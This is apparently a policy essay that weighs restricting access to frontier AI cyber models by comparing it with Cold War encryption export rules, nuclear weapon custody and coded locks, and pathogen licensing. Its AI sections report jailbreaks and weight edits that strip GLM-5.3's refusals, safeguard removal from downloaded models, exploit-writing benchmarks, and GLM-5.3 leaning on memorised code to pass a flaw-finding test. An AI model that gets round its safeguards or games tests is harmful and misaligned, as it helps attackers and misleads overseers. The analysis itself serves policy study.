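American law always allowed Americans to use strong encryption inside the country. But it classed encryption as a munition, so companies that wanted to sell it abroad needed a licence from the State Department, which consulted the NSA. From 1992, companies could get quick approval for mass-market software if its keys were no longer than 40 bits.

A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, and an attacker with no better method tries them one by one. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, took eight days to find the 40-bit key protecting a Netscape browser session, using spare computing time on about 120 workstations. A 128-bit key, which Netscape offered to American customers, has about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many possible values.

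A company could sell a strong version at home and a weak one abroad, but then it had to build, test and support both. Netscape did this, and many Americans still used the weak browser because getting the strong one took extra steps. In 1996 Lotus tried a compromise in which the international edition of its Notes software used 64-bit keys but revealed 24 of the bits to the NSA, leaving the agency only 40 to search. The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, concluded that year in *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* that export controls had reduced the supply of strong encryption inside the United States.

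The rules continued to harm security long after they ended. In 2015 researchers published two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that made modern browsers and servers use old export-grade encryption that developers had never removed.

### PGP and the Clipper chip

In June 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann gave away PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a program for strongly encrypting messages and files on a personal computer. Other people posted it online, and copies soon reached Europe. In 1993 the Customs Service began a criminal investigation into whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence, and prosecutors closed it in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had printed PGP's source code as a book, because the export rules did not restrict printed books. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and turned it back into working software.

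PGP made strong encryption available to anyone determined to have it, but most people did not use PGP because it was awkward and both sender and recipient needed the program. Most of the world's messages were still sent with weak encryption or none, so the export rules continued to serve the NSA fairly well.

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed to give telephones strong encryption that investigators could still decrypt. Each chip had its own permanent key, and the government would split a copy of that key between the National Institute of Standards and Technology and an office of the Treasury. At the start of each call, the chip sent a block of data containing that call's key, encrypted with the permanent key. An investigator with legal authority for a wiretap could use the block to identify the chip, obtain both halves of its permanent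 key from the agencies and decrypt the call.

The scheme was voluntary, and the government hoped to make it standard by buying the phones itself. Few others bought them. A foreign company had no reason to want a phone whose keys American agencies held, and an American criminal could legally use something else. The encryption method was secret, so outside experts could not inspect it. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that only a 16-bit checksum protected the block from forgery. After about 65,000 tries on average, which took under an hour, a user could produce a fake block that the receiving chip accepted but investigators could not use. The administration then promoted schemes in which private companies would hold the keys, but customers showed little interest.

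### Code as speech

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, but the State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in 1996 that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning it forced people to get official permission before speaking.

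A federal appeals panel agreed, two to one, in May 1999. It reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, and that officials could refuse a licence with almost no limits on their discretion, no firm deadline and no court review. The panel did not extend its ruling to object code. Four months later the full court withdrew the decision so that it could rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules, and no final appellate ruling followed.

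Other judges were divided. Philip Karn sued after the State Department let him export a cryptography book but not a disk containing the same source code, and a court in Washington rejected his suit in 1996. In April 2000, another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code but did not strike down the export rules.

Only part of Bernstein's argument helps open-weight developers. People don't read hundreds of billions of numbers to learn how a colleague solved a problem, so weights look more like object code than source code. The panel's objection to official discretion applies more readily, because a rule that let officials forbid publication without criteria, deadlines or review would have much the same defects.

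### What ended the controls?

The government relaxed its export controls in stages. In late 1996 it moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's ordinary export list and let companies export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to add a way for the authorities to recover the keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. That September officials dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products and allowed stronger ones for banks, insurers and online merchants, among others. From January 2000 companies could export retail products with any key length to almost every country after a one-time review, and programmers could post source code online if they notified the government.

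Commercial pressure did the most to relax the export controls on encryption, and foreign competition made that pressure hard to resist. The early exemptions went to businesses with money to spend on secure products. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries in 1999, so American companies could argue that licensing cost them sales without keeping encryption from anyone. By then a majority of the House of Representatives had co-sponsored a bill to loosen the controls. Free copies of PGP were not enough alone, since they had circulated for almost nine years before the main relaxation. No appellate court issued a final decision against the rules, although the litigation probably helps explain why the rules treated published source code leniently.

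These causes overlapped because some foreign products were also free. Fortify, a free program from Australia, restored full-strength encryption to the weakened browser that Netscape exported. People who download an AI model can make a similar change by removing its safeguards.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

An open model's lag is the time since a closed model first reached the same score. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the blogger yaroslavvb (2026) warns that this differs from the gap in score between the open model and the best closed model. In June, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI), matched the general ability that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier, but its score of 51 was well below Fable 5's 60.

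The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. In May 2026 it estimated that since January the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on the index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its estimate in October 2025 was three months. These figures measure general ability, and a model can be closer to the frontier in mathematics than in hacking.

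In July, AISI measured models' cyber ability directly on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind. On the 32-step simulated attack that Mythos Preview had been the first to finish, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released just under seven months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025.

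Only eight of the 70 tasks were at expert level, so the comparison has little data on the most dangerous capabilities. AISI also put less weight on the simulated attacks because it had few of them, and it did not tune the open models for their best performance. Most importantly for Mythos Preview, AISI said it could not predict from its results whether open models would repeat the large jump that closed models had made in April. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open model at its release but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

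A newer estimate is less favourable to open models. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October) estimates that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, matches the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's cyber index. The two organisations used different tasks, so this does not show that the gap has widened since AISI's tests.

### The argument over Kimi K3

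Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in mid-July, while the White House was helping to choose who could use the newest American models. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, the Chinese model matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. "This is how you lose the AI race," wrote David Sacks, who had argued since June that access restrictions would slow American companies.

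Kimi K3 was much further behind on hacking. A joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated attack, while the most capable American models completed 28.5. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The leading American models averaged about 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber*. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards.

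These results weaken Sacks' argument without refuting it. In July the restrictions still protected a capability that Kimi K3 lacked. But Kimi K3 attempted everything the testers asked, and TechInformed reported that Moonshot soon published the weights under its own licence. An American company that wanted a strong general model without waiting for US government approval could now download a foreign one and keep it.

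The White House framework for reviewing frontier models does not fill this gap because it so far leaves out open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Including them would extend the review to American developers of open models, but the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai could ignore a voluntary American review.

### How much time did restricting Mythos buy?

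If a comparable open model arrives *L* months after a closed one, restricting the closed model can give defenders a lead of at most *L* months before attackers can download the same capability. A rival's hosted model, a theft or a leak can end that lead sooner. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and adding the published estimates of *L* to that date gives these dates for a comparable open model.

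| Estimate | What it measured | Lag | Implied date of an open equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 months | Early July 2026 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months | Early August |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on short cyber tasks | 4 to 5 months | Early August to early September |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on simulated attacks | Just under 7 months | Early November |
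| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 on a cyber index | 6 to 7 months | Early October to early November |

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That put the planned release at about 28 August, 4.7 months after Mythos Preview was announced. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how Z.ai worked with vetted security partners during the delay, which amounted to a small staged release.

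Whether GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview depends on the test. On 29 September, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) said that models with similar capabilities "have now arrived". GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic figures reported in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). With so few successes, chance could easily explain a difference of six.

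Barry's estimate suggests the opposite, because six to seven months before GLM-5.3's announcement is mid-January to mid-February, well before Mythos Preview existed. Both findings can be right, because building exploits for one browser engine is only part of what a broad cyber index measures. Anthropic also has an interest in the comparison, which supports its case for Glasswing and makes a free competitor look dangerous.

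By about the end of August, an open model seems to have matched Mythos Preview at exploit building, one of its most dangerous skills, but probably not in every skill. The forecast of August to November was therefore reasonable, though the match in exploit building came towards the early end of that range.

Defenders who got the model late had much less time than *L*.

| Who got Mythos Preview | Access began | Days until 28 August | Days until 7 November |
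|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing's launch partners | 7 April | 143 | 214 |
| About 150 organisations added later | 2 June at the earliest | 87 | 158 |
| CISA, with full access | About 10 June | 79 | 150 |

If the earlier date is right, CISA lost almost half the head start while it waited. Repairing software and installing the fixes also takes up part of the head start. Restricting a model therefore works best when the gatekeeper admits useful defenders quickly, which may mean accepting some added risk of a leak.

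### Is a few months worth having?

A lead of a few months can be valuable because repairs made during it keep working after it ends. Mozilla's 271 fixes in Firefox still protect users from anyone who later uses an open model to target the same flaws. Defenders can also use open models. The Next Web reported that Hugging Face, which hosts many of them, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls that overstated, because a hospital cannot adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its methods in a week.

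Research on Firefox supports Papadatos. Developers of open-source software often publish a fix before users receive the update, and the published code can reveal the flaw. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each, and the attacks required only one click from the victim. Finding a flaw early is therefore of limited use if the fix takes weeks to reach users.

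Scarce hardware protects less than it seems to, because an attacker can rent a machine or pay someone else to run the model. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that GLM-5.3 has about 700 billion parameters. At one byte each, they fill 700 gigabytes, while a large consumer graphics card holds about 32. AISI estimated that one full run of its simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models it also ran. According to Kumari, Anthropic got the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash to combine two known flaws into an attack using $20.40 and 20 minutes of human attention.

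Hardware costs slow down anyone who wants to run thousands of attempts at once. They also give cloud companies a chance to refuse suspicious customers, although a customer who runs a private copy on a rented machine need not show the company any prompts. The need for a data centre may be temporary, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware caught up with frontier performance within a year.

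The best reason to doubt that open models are so close is that public benchmarks may make the gap look smaller than it is. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers are less likely to have trained on. It concluded that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would lengthen Epoch AI's four months to nearly eight. The post adds that private testers often run open models through outside companies, whose versions may perform worse, so the private results could exaggerate the gap.

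Memorisation can also mislead testers. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 had drawn on code reconstructed from memory in roughly 80% of the successful runs it examined on one flaw-finding test, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). A model that remembers the original code can spot what the testers changed, but this does not help it find a flaw in unfamiliar software. Irregular saw closed models do the same, so memorisation inflates the scores of both open and closed models and may not change the gap between them much. In a separate set of 13 attack scenarios, GLM-5.3 refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model.

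There is also evidence that Anthropic's lead was smaller from the start. In April the security company AISLE showed eight models the code containing a FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos Preview. All eight, including a small open model, recognised the flaw, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. But AISLE had already told them where to look, and results on another of Anthropic's examples were much more uneven. By July, GLM-5.2 had beaten Claude models at detecting one common type of flaw. But Drew Dennison of the security firm Semgrep said in SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* that Mythos' real strength was producing working exploits, and "nothing open-weight is close to that". Anthropic's ExploitBench results suggest that this stopped being true within about two months.

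The safeguards built into open models add little delay. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic's researchers could also edit GLM-5.3's weights to weaken its refusals while keeping most of its normal abilities.

### Where encryption is a poor comparison

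Strong encryption mainly protects the people who use it. When it spread, the police and intelligence agencies lost access to some messages, but shoppers, banks and companies became safer. A model that writes exploits can help an attacker immediately, but it helps defenders only if they act on what it finds. The good outcome of the encryption dispute is therefore weak evidence that giving up control of hacking models would also turn out well.

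Making a dangerous model inconvenient to obtain also achieves less than making encryption inconvenient did. Export rules could preserve much of the NSA's access to foreign messages as long as most people used weak encryption, even if a few thousand had PGP. But a few capable criminals with GLM-5.3 can do serious damage even if nobody else downloads it.

Other differences favour control. A 128-bit key is still far too long to find by trying every value, so once strong encryption had spread, the government had little left to restrict. AI models become outdated much faster. According to SC Media, GPT-5.6 had surpassed Mythos Preview on ExploitBench by July. A government that can no longer control access to one model can still restrict its successor, and trusted defenders can keep a lead of roughly *L* months over attackers who rely on open models. That lead is useful as long as each new model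 finds serious flaws that the previous one missed.

A student could write a strong encryption program from published mathematics, but only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model. Governments can put pressure on those companies before they publish the weights. China's government has that power over the developers of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, and it has proposed licensing some open-weight releases.

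## Nuclear weapons: keeping custody away from those who would use them

Nobody can copy a finished nuclear bomb, so a government that builds them knows how many it has and can guard each one. From 1947 the United States used this advantage to keep atomic bombs away from its own armed forces. A civilian agency held every bomb at first, transferred most of them to the military during the 1950s and handed over the last in 1967. By then coded locks provided some of the protection that Congress had assigned to civilian guards.

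### Why Congress chose civilians

The army, which had built the first bombs, backed a bill in 1945 that would have let serving officers run a new atomic agency. Congress instead passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which set up an Atomic Energy Commission with five civilian members. The commission would produce all nuclear weapons and keep them by default, but the president could direct it to deliver some to the armed forces, according to The President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, objected to civilian custody, as Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* notes.

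The fullest account of what followed is *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), a formerly secret study by the Pentagon's Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy). According to the study, supporters of the act thought such a force belonged with civilians who answered directly to the president, and they expected scientists to cooperate more willingly with a civilian agency.

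Custody mattered more because the government had no settled rule on who could order an atomic attack. Army Secretary Kenneth Royall suggested that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, might authorise one themselves, according to a book extract on CrimeReads. While the commission held the bombs, the services could not have carried out such an attack unless the president first released a weapon.

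In April 1947 President Truman learned that the United States had only about 13 bombs to release, none of them assembled, and no trained teams to assemble them.

### The request of July 1948

The armed forces argued that they might need the bombs at very short notice and that crews could rely only on weapons they had handled, assembled and repaired themselves. They also wanted a single chain of command from the president down to the units that would fight. They said that if two agencies shared control of a weapon, someone might fail to act in a crisis because it was unclear whose job it was.

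Norris Bradbury, director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, replied that the bombs were too complicated for the military to look after. They needed constant inspection by specialists, who could also use what they found to improve the design. The objection was reasonable in 1948, but it would hold only until the armed forces had trained their own specialists.

The Soviet Union began blockading Berlin on 24 June 1948, and Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe but kept the atomic bombs in the United States. On 21 July the defense secretary, James Forrestal, asked Truman to transfer the stockpile from the civilian Atomic Energy Commission to the military. The meeting lasted 15 minutes, according to *Meeting with the President* (1948), notes by the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal. Lilienthal told Truman that the technical arguments mattered less than the broad policy, which only a president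 could decide. The Army secretary, Kenneth Royall, complained that 98% of the money for atomic energy went on weapons, which made no sense "if we aren't going to use them". Lilienthal thought this was unlikely to reassure a president who was deciding whether to trust the military with the bomb. Lilienthal was a party to the dispute, so his account may be unkind to the other side.

Truman refused. In a public statement on 24 July, he called control of the whole atomic programme, including custody of the weapons, "the proper function of the civil authorities" (Truman Library, 1948). In his formal reply to Forrestal, he also cited the close connection between custody and weapons research, the efficiency of the existing arrangements and the world situation. Forrestal understood that Truman might reconsider after the November election.

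The refusal left the commission responsible for the bombs, but military personnel worked on them. In 1950 one permanent storage site, code-named Baker, had 11 commission employees and about 500 military personnel, roughly 200 of whom provided security. The soldiers inspected and maintained the bombs under the commission's supervision. The 11 civilians could not have stopped the soldiers from taking the weapons, so the arrangement depended on officers obeying the law.

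### How civilian custody ended

Early atomic bombs had a removable nuclear core, without which they could not produce a nuclear explosion. Truman could therefore give the armed forces bombs without cores and leave the cores with the commission. He began doing this in 1950, when the Korean War made the Pentagon worry about its readiness elsewhere, especially in Europe. In April 1951 he released a small number of cores as well. The commission's new chairman, Gordon Dean, learned of the military's request indirectly and telephoned the White House, but Truman had already decided.

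| Year | What the armed forces gained | What the commission still held | Approximate stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Bombs without cores, for training and for use from Britain, Guam and aircraft carriers | All the cores | 300 |
| 1951 | A few cores, sent to Guam | Nearly all the cores | 440 |
| 1953 | Cores to match the bombs on carriers and at bases under full American control | The other cores | 1,160 |
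| 1955 | More weapons at overseas and domestic bases | The reserve, and all weapons above 600 kilotons | 2,280 |
| 1959 | Every weapon outside the central reserve, about 82% of the total | The reserve | 12,300 |
| 1967 | The reserve | No finished weapons | 30,000 |

The demand for readiness weakened civilian custody the most. A practice alert in June 1955 showed that the commission's handover of weapons in an emergency could face potentially serious delays. From 1956 certain military commanders could declare a defence emergency, and the commission's custodians would then release all finished weapons without asking the president. In the same period President Eisenhower gave the armed forces advance authority to use nuclear weapons to defend the United States against air attack. Later, missiles that had to be ready within minutes carried their warheads all the time, and newer designs sealed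 the core inside the weapon, so civilians could no longer keep it in a separate vault.

Dispersing weapons to many places also weakened the commission's control. Eisenhower wanted the commission to keep custody of the most powerful bombs even at military bases and on ships, so it had to station civilians there. The Pentagon complained that this slowed operations and that a civilian's presence on a ship might reveal its cargo to spies. In late 1956 the commission began appointing commanding officers as its custodians, so a ship's captain could hold nuclear bombs on the commission's behalf, even though civilian custody was meant to keep them from the navy.

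As the stockpile grew, separate custody began to look like an expensive duplication. The United States had nearly a thousand times as many nuclear weapons in 1959 as in 1947, and the services wanted far more. At hearings in 1956 and 1957, General James Gavin said the army alone needed 151,000.

In February 1961 the commission told the new president, John F. Kennedy, that it would delay Eisenhower's last dispersal plan, partly because it thought the transfers were eroding civilian control. Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric disagreed, and Kennedy let the plan proceed for American forces. The Pentagon had a fair point, since a 1947 law had placed the armed forces under a civilian secretary. But that secretary was in the same chain of command as the bomber crews, while the commission was outside it, so a general could not simply order the commission's staff to release a bomb.

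By 1966 the commission had custody of only about 1,800 weapons, and they were stored at Pentagon sites. Its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, proposed giving up custody, which would eliminate 36 jobs and save $293,000 a year. President Johnson ordered the transfer in February 1967. The Pentagon history describes the dispute as beginning bitterly and ending in harmony, but this account may be biased because the Pentagon won.

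### American bombs on allied aircraft

American forces deployed nuclear weapons to 27 countries and territories during the Cold War, according to the National Security Archive's *United States Secretly Deployed Nuclear Bombs In 27 Countries and Territories* (1999). Some were for allied forces to use. In 1957 the United States offered warheads to its NATO allies on condition that Americans kept custody until war began. By early 1960 NATO's supreme commander had authorised some allied squadrons to keep two aircraft ready to take off within 15 minutes. From July those aircraft could be loaded with complete American bombs.

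Officials disagreed about whether the Americans still had custody of those bombs. NATO's military headquarters defined custody as enough control to stop anyone from getting a weapon without permission, except by force. Representative Chet Holifield, a senior member of the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, thought custody ended when the aircraft took off. The committee's chairman, Senator Clinton Anderson, thought it ended as soon as someone attached the bomb to a foreign plane. Ramey's *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy* reports that they debated this at a closed hearing on 2 February 1960, and that a well-informed story appeared in a New York newspaper the next morning.

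Holifield took a subcommittee to inspect the European bases late that year. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who travelled with it, later recalled a single young American sentry with a rifle guarding aircraft that carried nuclear bombs. In its report, the subcommittee questioned whether the alert procedures were legal and complained that the Pentagon had introduced them without telling Congress. It also recommended a technical remedy, a permissive action link on every weapon in NATO Europe.

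### Locks in place of guards

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock built into or attached to a nuclear weapon. Whoever has the weapon cannot arm it without a code, which a higher authority keeps and sends only when it authorizes the weapon's use. PALs were meant to prevent "an Ally seizing a weapon" or "a psychotic attempt to fire one", in the words of documents quoted in the National Security Archive's *JFK Wondered Whether Control of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Assigned to NATO Allies*.

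Kennedy stopped sending weapons for allied forces until plans for the locks were under way. At the *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962) on 1 May, his national security adviser and Pentagon officials told the committee that he had decided to resume shipments. His order of 6 June, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those for American forces. He therefore treated unauthorised use by Americans as a risk too.

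The Joint Committee supported the locks but worried that the government might install them in every weapons system before it had any experience with them. The administration still moved quickly, and in March 1963 it gave the project the highest national priority, according to the US National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963). By 1968 the Pentagon was extending the locks to weapons in the Pacific.

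Adoption was uneven because a lock that prevents unauthorised use can also prevent authorised use if the code does not arrive. This worried the navy most, since a submarine may be out of contact during a war. American missile submarines had no equivalent lock until the 1990s and relied on a requirement that several crew members act together.

PALs share an important feature with hosted access to an AI model. Someone who has the bomb, or an account with the developer, still needs the controller's approval at the time of use. But a crew that has received the code needs no further permission, whereas a developer can still cut off a user. A stolen bomb also stays locked, while a thief who runs stolen model weights avoids the developer's account checks.

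### Were the Minuteman codes all zeros?

US officials also considered whether to put locks on Minuteman missiles, which the United States keeps in underground silos. In August 1963 they put off a decision until they had a feasibility report, according to the US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963). The air force later installed a system that required a code before a crew could launch.

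Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the 1970s, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command, the air force command in charge of the missiles, had set the codes to zeros. He said his crew's checklist told them to check that the panel showed only zeros, and that this lasted until 1977. By his account, Robert McNamara, the defense secretary who had promoted the locks, was shocked when he found out decades later. The air force denied the claim in a statement to Congress that became public in 2014, saying that a code of eight zeros had never been used to enable a Minuteman missile.

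Blair's testimony deserves weight because he had worked with the equipment he described, but it is stronger evidence about his own unit and period than about the whole force since the 1960s. The air force had the records but also an obvious interest in denying the story, so neither account settles the matter.

If Blair was right, the locks added almost no control during those years, because the crews knew the code. One officer alone still could not have started a war, since launching took several people acting together. But a military command would have removed a safeguard that civilian leaders thought they still had. An organisation that values readiness has a motive to do this, so whoever orders a lock also needs a way to check that it is in use.

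### Separate custodians in the Soviet Union

Soviet leaders also kept warheads away from the forces that would fire them. In the early 1950s, the ministry that built the warheads stored them as well. By the end of the decade, most had passed to the 12th Main Directorate, a special branch of the defence ministry with its own depots, guards and technicians. The directorate reported to the defence minister, so a local commander could not simply order its staff to hand over a warhead.

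During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the main store of warheads for the Soviet medium-range missiles was hours by road from some of the missile sites. The directorate protected the leadership from a disobedient unit, but because it was military, unlike the American commission, it offered little protection from a disloyal defence minister.

Like the United States, the Soviet Union gave up separate storage of warheads for its long-range missiles to keep them ready for launch. It began keeping the warheads on the missiles in the 1960s, and then relied on codes and blocking devices controlled by the General Staff, the armed forces' central command. Separate storage lasted longer for shorter-range weapons and bombs.

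### The generals' revolt, April 1961

France was preparing its fourth nuclear test in the Algerian Sahara when four generals rebelled against President Charles de Gaulle, who was moving towards Algerian independence. Before dawn, paratroopers surrounded the residence of the French government's representative in Algiers, according to TIME's *Algeria* (1961). The nuclear device was at Reggane, more than 1,000 kilometres to the south. Its security depended partly on whether officers in the desert obeyed the government or the rebels.

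The test took place on 25 April, just before the revolt collapsed. Arms Control Wonk's *A Nuclear Coup* (2012), which discusses a study by the French analyst Bruno Tertrais, repeats the story that French scientists rushed the explosion to keep the device out of the generals' hands, but qualifies it with "the story goes". Tertrais also included the episode in a comparative volume (Sokolski and Tertrais, *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises*, 2013). RAND's announcement *A New Book from Brian Michael Jenkins* (2013) says the generals "conceivably might have ended up with a nuclear device" and leaves open whether Paris brought the test forward.

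The explosion was very small, at under one kiloton, which is consistent with a rushed test, but a technical fault could also have caused it. The timing is also weak evidence by itself, because France was already preparing the test when the revolt began.

The evidence shows that a rebellion broke out in the territory where France was keeping a nuclear device, and that the rebels did not get it. The device was experimental rather than a weapon ready to drop from an aircraft, since France had no operational nuclear bomb until 1964. It might still have been useful to the rebels for bargaining, but the French government could end that danger by exploding it.

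### The Moscow coup, August 1991

The Soviet case was more serious because it involved the leaders of a country with tens of thousands of working weapons. On 18 August 1991, plotters who included the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, and the head of the KGB isolated President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea. They cut his communications, including the link to the "nuclear briefcase" that officers carried for him. The officers took the briefcase back to Moscow the next day, according to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand*.

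The briefcase let the president send his permission to the General Staff, which would then issue the launch codes. It could not launch a missile itself. Yazov had a second briefcase, and the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Moiseyev, had the third. For about three days, the lawful president could neither give permission nor effectively refuse it, while Yazov, one of the plotters, controlled part of the system.

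This was a failure of political control, but it does not show that a launch was close. The plotters wanted power in Moscow, and no public evidence shows that they tried to use a nuclear weapon. According to later accounts, including Blair's, the commanders of the rocket forces, air force and navy agreed to ignore any launch order from the plotters. If so, the country depended on three officers deciding that an order from their minister was unlawful. The locks and separate depots could stop a rebellious regiment from using a warhead, but they offered much less protection against plotters who held the offices in charge of those safeguards.

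## Dangerous pathogens: registered laboratories and cleared people

Through the Federal Select Agent Program, the United States registers the laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens and clears each person who has access to them. "Select agents" are the pathogens and toxins that the government lists as potentially severe threats to people, animals or crops. The government does not try to keep them all in its own custody, because pathogens can multiply, unlike nuclear bombs, and hospitals, universities and vaccine makers have good reasons to work with them.

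### From mail order to a licence

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio microbiologist with white supremacist ties, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by mail from a culture collection in Maryland. The supplier became suspicious when he called to ask about the delivery, and the authorities recovered the vials. No law prohibited him from owning the bacteria, but he had misrepresented himself in the order. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud and received probation.

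Congress responded in the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996, which required the health department to list dangerous agents and regulate their transfer. Findings reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins* (2010) call for regulating possession too, while preserving access for people with "legitimate objectives". But the rules that took effect in 1997 covered only laboratories that sent or received listed agents, so a laboratory that only kept agents it already had did not need to register.

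In autumn 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to news organisations and two senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. Investigators had no complete list of the laboratories that held anthrax. In October Congress made it a crime for certain "restricted persons", such as people convicted of serious crimes, to possess select agents. In 2002 it extended the ban to anyone who had not registered, with penalties of up to ten years in prison, according to a congressional committee report. The Bioterrorism Act of that year also regulated possession and use, under a programme that began in 2003.

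### How a laboratory and its staff get access

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs the programme for threats to people, and the Department of Agriculture runs it for threats to animals and crops. They share responsibility for agents that threaten both people and animals. The figures below come from the Federal Select Agent Program's latest annual report, which covers 2024.

| Step | Who decides | Result in 2024 |
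|---|---|---|
| Register the laboratory | CDC or Agriculture | 230 registered at the end of the year, 7 of them newly approved |
| Clear each person | CDC or Agriculture, after an FBI records check | 8,902 people cleared at the end of the year, 18 refused during it |
| Approve each transfer | CDC or Agriculture | 231 approved |
| Inspect | CDC, Agriculture or both | 196 inspections |
| Suspend or revoke a registration | CDC or Agriculture | None |

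The agencies publish the list of agents and must review it every two years (Federal Register, 2024). They proposed their latest changes in January 2024 and finalized them that December. Scientists can therefore check whether a pathogen needs a licence and object to proposed changes before the list is updated.

A laboratory applies by listing the agents it wants, the people who will have access, the work they will do and the rooms they will use, and inspectors then visit. The certificate lasts up to three years and covers only the agents, activities and location it names. The laboratory must appoint a Responsible Official, who is responsible for compliance and must be physically present at the site. The laboratory also needs permission to change its work. In 2024 the agencies approved 551 changes to research projects' stated aims or supporting documents.

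Under the current regulations in the eCFR, a person has "access" if they can get hold of an agent, even if they never handle it. A cleaner who could reach an agent must have clearance or a cleared escort. Under the statute as reproduced by FindLaw, the laboratory must first decide that a person has a "legitimate need". The FBI then searches its records for facts that make someone a restricted person. Of the 18 people refused in 2024, seven were in the country unlawfully, six had been convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, and three used illegal drugs. The other two were under indictment or had been the subject of a formal mental health ruling.

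The pathogen rules exclude people because of their nationality only if they are nationals of a country that the State Department has designated as supporting international terrorism, and permanent residents of the United States can be cleared even then. A Canadian scientist working lawfully in the United States is therefore eligible, but the Commerce Department's first order against Anthropic would have required a licence for that scientist to use a chatbot.

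Clearance lasts three years at most. The agencies may also refuse or withdraw it if a federal law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects the person of terrorism or of working for a foreign power. Anyone refused can appeal. Four people did so in 2024, and none succeeded.

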